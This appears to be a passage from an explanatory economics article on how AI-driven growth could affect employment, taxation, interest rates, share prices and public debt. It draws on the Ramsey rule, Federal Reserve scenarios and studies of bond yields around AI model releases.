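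Capital's share of income hasn't yet risen sharply either. Nordhaus found only modest increases, which other forces could easily explain, and Trammell and Korinek report that extending the analysis to 2025 doesn't change his conclusions. Like the growth figures, these data don't rule out the extreme scenario, but they count against the view that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

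The Federal Reserve now takes the possibility of large job losses seriously enough to model it. In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, a speech in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh (2026) outlined three possible paths for the economy. He called the technology "super intelligence", the term the American government now requires, so the phrase covers ordinary AI.

In the most favourable scenario, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment. In the second, growth is also high, but AI displaces some workers and unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI falls short of expectations after heavy investment, share prices fall and unemployment rises further. The economy later recovers "but without the productivity gains", according to the speech as quoted in Inquisitr's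 *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that staff had begun using simple models to assess them. The most accurate scenario might lie outside all three, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026). Warsh also thought growth could settle "substantially higher than the long-run average", a description that fits 4% as well as 20%. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he spent more time on AI's downsides than in earlier speeches.

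The path with high growth and high unemployment resembles the extreme scenario in the paper by Korinek and colleagues, but it isn't independent support for it, because Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, is a member of the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, Harris calls Jones and the other members "true believers" whose conclusions are already known, meaning they believe AI will let the economy grow faster without inflation. The label fits Jones poorly on the speed of growth, since the case for slow gains rests heavily on his work on bottlenecks.

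### Taxes, transfers and ownership

Revenue from taxes on wages would shrink as a share of the economy. A 25% tax on all pay raises 15% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, and 5% when it is 20%. In the tenfold example, the tax still raises 3.3 times as much money, enough to employ the same number of teachers and nurses if their pay has risen in line with the average. It would not pay for generous incomes for large numbers of people without work.

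Taxing capital income would reach most of the new wealth, but it would also reduce the reward for investing, and investors can move money abroad. A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, and owners of capital pay it when they spend. But unemployed people pay it too, so it would need to come with cash transfers. The very rich could also defer the tax by leaving their fortunes invested.

The main economic objection to large transfers is that they could slow growth. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital, so moving income from capital owners to workers could reduce investment. In the simple model where machines do all the work, an economy that invests 20% of output and grows at 20% a year would slow to 15% growth if investment fell to 16% of output.

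Whether people without capital would gain from that trade depends on the time horizon. Suppose they receive 20% of output without redistribution and 50% with it. After ten years they would be about 63% better off with redistribution, despite the slower growth. If the growth gap lasted, the advantage from redistribution would disappear after about 22 years. But without redistribution the labour share would probably keep falling, so that date would come later or never. In the short run, transfers could raise output if mass unemployment had left firms short of customers.

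Wider ownership of capital would give people a direct share of the gains. A public fund that owned a quarter of all capital would receive 20% of output if capital's share rose to 80%. If output were ten times today's level, that would be over three times what all workers earn now, before deducting the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Acquiring the stake would be difficult. Buying it before investors expect explosive growth would be far cheaper than buying it afterwards, but would commit public money in anticipation of growth that may not happen.

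Competition between AI companies could spread some of the gains without government transfers. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve in August 2026, Warsh asked how much of the surplus would go to AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and how much would eventually reach other businesses and consumers. Customers would benefit if competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of providing it, but cheaper AI would be little help to someone who has lost their income.

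Some economists would rather steer technology towards tools that help workers than compensate people afterwards. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this could work permanently, because giving up cheaper machines would become increasingly costly. Anthropic, which would gain from rapid adoption of AI, argues in a policy paper that the central challenge is sharing growth widely, not stimulating it.

The right response depends on the kind of automation. Retraining makes sense if displaced office workers can become electricians, but it won't help if machines can do every job. Korinek and colleagues list options from retraining to new forms of insurance and income support. A government unsure which kind is coming could tie payments to capital's share of national income, so that they stay small unless that share rises.

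## What explosive growth would do to interest rates and share prices

Curr argued in the briefing that explosive growth could send interest rates soaring and that share prices might rise or fall. Both conclusions follow from the standard economics of saving. The relevant interest rate is the real one, which is the nominal rate minus expected inflation.

### Why interest rates would rise

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. A medical student who will earn a surgeon's salary would rather borrow, and in an explosive economy most people might want to do the same. They can't all borrow at once, because someone has to lend, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people agree to put off spending.

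Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they already spend. Let *c* be the percentage by which its value falls when spending rises by 1%. A high *c* means that people strongly prefer to keep their spending even from year to year. If spending grows at the rate *g*, a dollar next year is worth about *c* × *g* less than a dollar today. People also discount it by a further *d* out of impatience (*d* stood for wear on machines in an earlier formula). Lending is worthwhile only if the real interest rate *r* makes up for both:

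*r* = *d* + *c* × *g*

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. With *d* at 1%, it gives these real interest rates:

| Growth per year | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The rule is an approximation that becomes less accurate at high rates. For 20% growth and a *c* of 2, the exact answer is about 45%.

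The left-hand column may be closest to the data. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, rates rose by about half a point on average, which would put *c* near 0.5. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and forecasters didn't expect growth near 20% in any country in the data.

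Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people who don't know whether they will gain from AI save more as a precaution. The standard formula subtracts *c*²/2 times the variance of growth. If growth typically differed from its average by 20 percentage points and *c* were 2, this would lower the 41% in the table by eight percentage points.

Firms would also want to borrow far more. In the simplest model of a machine-run economy, 20% growth at today's rate of investment requires machines that return about 120% a year after depreciation, and firms would compete to borrow at any interest rate below that. People would save more at such high rates, which would raise growth further.

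In Epoch AI's GATE model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Companies were actually spending hundreds of billions. The world could raise that much only by consuming a lot less or giving up most other investment. The model's figure assumes investors know that AI is about to automate most work, so it is a better guide to the strength of the incentive to invest than to likely spending.

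### Why share prices could go either way

A share is worth the value today of the profits it will pay out. Explosive growth would raise those profits, but it would also raise the interest rate that investors use to discount them. If payouts grow in line with the economy for ever, the price of a share, as a multiple of next year's payout, is

1 / (*r* + *p* − *g*)

where *p* is the extra return that investors demand for taking risk. Replacing *r* with the Ramsey rule turns this into

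1 / (*d* + *p* + (*c* − 1) × *g*)

so the effect of growth depends on whether *c* is above or below one. With *d* at 1% and *p* at 5%:

| *c* | Price at 2% growth | Price at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 times payout | 50 times payout |
| 1 | 17 times | 17 times |
| 2 | 13 times | 4 times |

If *c* is 0.7 or less, the formula gives no finite price at 20% growth, mainly because it assumes that such growth lasts for ever, which nobody could expect. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often set *c* above one, while papers on asset prices typically set it below one. The two fields would therefore disagree even about whether share prices would rise or fall. Chow and colleagues also cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a *c* of 10, at which news of faster growth would make share prices collapse.

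Profits could also outgrow the economy, since capital's share of income would probably rise. If it rose from 40% to 80%, profits would double relative to output. However, today's shareholders might not receive those profits. Chow and colleagues point out that the winning AI company might not be listed on a stock exchange, or a government might seize it. If AI caused human extinction, shares would be worth nothing.

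The effect on existing bonds is easier to judge. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in ten years would lose 80% of its value if the real interest rate jumped from 3% to 21%. Land could become very expensive if AI can replace workers but not land, although higher interest rates would make future rents worth less today.

### Debt, mortgages and central banks

Explosive growth would not automatically rescue indebted governments. Leaving aside new deficits, the ratio of debt to GDP grows at roughly the interest rate minus the growth rate. If *c* is 1, that gap is one point at any rate of growth, so explosive growth makes no difference to the ratio in the long run. If *c* is 0.5, growth of 20% exceeds an interest rate of 11%, and the ratio falls. If *c* is 2, the same growth leaves a gap of 21 points, and a government that owes a year's GDP would need a budget surplus, before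 interest, of about a fifth of GDP to keep the ratio steady.

Governments that had locked in fixed rates for decades would fare better in the transition, since they would keep paying the old rates while their tax revenue grew. Countries that borrow on world markets but miss out on the growth would fare worst. If such a country had debt equal to its GDP and faced a real rate of 21%, its interest payments would eventually reach 21% of GDP, more than many poor countries collect in tax.

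A modest acceleration in growth would help America's public finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung and Paron with Hanno Lustig, starts from official budget projections. When growth slows, federal spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. When growth speeds up, spending likewise rises much less than revenue. In their projection, an extra half-point of productivity growth a year would hold the debt to about 124% of GDP in 2055, rather than 172%, even if real interest rates rose one for one with growth. They warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The projections also reflect ordinary growth, in which wages rise with output. If AI moved income from wages to capital, which America taxes more lightly, the gain would be smaller.

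A new $300,000 mortgage at a real rate of 21% would cost $63,000 a year in interest. A borrower whose pay rose by 20% a year could soon afford this, but one whose pay stayed flat could not. Much lower rates already worry investors. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Ashok Bhatia of the asset manager Neuberger estimated that American growth would suffer once real yields reached 3-4%.

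Central banks set short-term interest rates, but they can't keep real rates far below the level that balances saving and investment without causing inflation. If that level rose to 21%, a central bank that wanted 2% inflation would have to set its rate at about 23%. If the bank kept its rate at 4%, almost everyone would want to borrow, and spending would outrun even a fast-growing supply of goods. The bank would also have to recognise the change from statistics that arrive months late.

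Falling prices for AI-made goods would also cause a problem for inflation targeting. If half of all spending went on goods whose prices fell by 30% a year, the prices of everything else would have to rise by 34% a year for inflation to average 2%. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why inflation targeting may fall short when productivity rises quickly. One alternative, which the economist George Selgin proposed in his book *Less Than Zero*, is to let average prices fall as productivity rises.

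### Whether markets expected an explosion

The Ramsey rule provides a check on Curr's remark that markets were very far from pricing in explosive growth. The 30-year real yield on American government bonds averaged 2.58% in December 2025, five months after the issue appeared, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). If *d* is 1% and *c* is 1, that yield corresponds to growth of about 1.6% a year.

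In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, was near. People have little reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich, and none if they expect it to kill them. A yearly extinction risk of 2% adds about two percentage points to *d*. Long-term real rates should therefore rise if investors expect either outcome.

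At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was just 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30-50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. That bet has since made money, though not necessarily because of AI.

The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it can't show how bond traders would price the risk of human extinction.

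Low rates also rule out less than they seem to. Suppose growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then, if AI delivered an explosion, run at 20% for the next 20. With *d* at 1% and *c* at 1, the 30-year real rate depends on the chance that investors give the explosion:

| Chance of an explosion | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15% |

The rate barely moves when the odds of explosive growth are low. A bond is most useful to its owner if that growth never comes and money stays scarce, so those futures largely determine its price. For the same reason, a 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would add less than 0.4 percentage points. A yield of 2.58% is therefore good evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth, but it doesn't show whether they gave it a one-in-ten chance. The leader-writer's argument relied only on low odds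 like these.

The link between growth and interest rates could also fail. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that growth "is not really one thing". It can bring new goods as well as more of the existing ones. A person who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing in 20 years has a good reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept that the link could break if growth brings new goods, or if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours.

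Inequality might weaken it too, since people who expect no share of the gains will keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that investors influence markets in proportion to their wealth, so the preferences of the newly rich would dominate.

### How bond yields moved when AI companies released new models

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. If AI matters to investors in government bonds, yields should move when those investors learn from a new model how fast the technology is advancing.

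Andrews and Farboodi (2025) released the first draft of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI*, in the same month as The Economist's articles. They examined 15 AI release dates in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields on American government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, whereas optimists would predict a rise. In their simple model, the fall could mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts, or that they thought either "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (growth fast enough to end scarcity) was less likely. Bond prices can't distinguish doom from bliss, since money is useless after either. Marginal Revolution answered "No" when it posted the abstract of a later draft that September under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025).

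The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* points to a different answer. It covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a model. Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the declines lasted about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found a statistically significant result over 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.04) but not over 30 (p = 0.13).

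Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The users' median date for general AI moved closer after 17 releases and further away after 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that brought good news about AI progress, and the statistical evidence for that group is stronger over both windows. They now conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, but no longer commit to a reason for the falls.

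They had reason to be cautious, because the old interpretation leads to implausible numbers. Taken literally, their model implies that each release cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI persuaded investors to stop expecting most of America's normal growth.

One rival explanation is unequal ownership. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while people who rely on wages fear for their jobs and buy safe bonds. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

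Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that paper's model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year interest rates to 10-16%. The same economist got both results from reasonable assumptions, which suggests that we can't tell from theory alone which way rates should move.

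Kung and Paron offer a more optimistic explanation, which is that faster growth would improve America's public finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept lower yields when they heard good news about AI. The size of this effect is unclear, since their post gives two figures, 0.7 and 1.01 points, for the fall in yields from the same small rise in growth. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of insurance against an American default moved little, though it should have fallen if this explanation were right.

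The most awkward evidence comes from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), which added many more open-weight models, the kind anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of 24 closed models but rose by about as much around 23 open ones. Across all 47, the effect was roughly zero. Investors might think that open models spread the gains more widely or make more firms borrow to invest. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, and Andrews and Farboodi now rely on there being one. With so few releases, many of them only weeks apart, the falls in yields could still reflect other news.

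### Real interest rates in late 2026

Since then, real rates have risen by far more than they moved around any model release. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) put the American ten-year real rate at 2.91% on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 points in a year. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure a few days later. Robertson reported that the 30-year rate was already around 3% in August, close to its highest in 18 years. Share prices were at record highs at the time, so higher real rates had not yet hurt them.

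AI is probably part of the reason. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it leads investors to expect faster growth. They think inflation and government deficits matter more. If AI caused a fifth of the past year's rise in the ten-year real rate, it added about 0.2 points, which would correspond to 0.2 points of extra growth a year with *c* at 1.

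AI companies also push up rates by borrowing, even if bond investors expect nothing unusual from the technology. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. But America's budget deficit is several times larger, at about $1.9 trillion for the year. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) considers the deficit the main cause of higher rates.

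When AI shares fell in early November, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that AI had not been driving yields. But a single week is weak evidence, and investors can decide that AI companies are overpriced without changing their minds about growth.

Three models compared by the economist Tom Lawler attribute much of the year's rise to higher expected short-term rates, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). This fits Brooks's explanation poorly, because fear of government debt should mostly add to the extra yield on top of expected short-term rates. It is consistent with investors expecting stronger growth, but also with their expecting the central bank to raise rates to fight inflation. Even after the rise, a ten-year real rate of 2.95% implies growth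 of just under 2% a year under the Ramsey rule, with *d* at 1% and *c* at 1.
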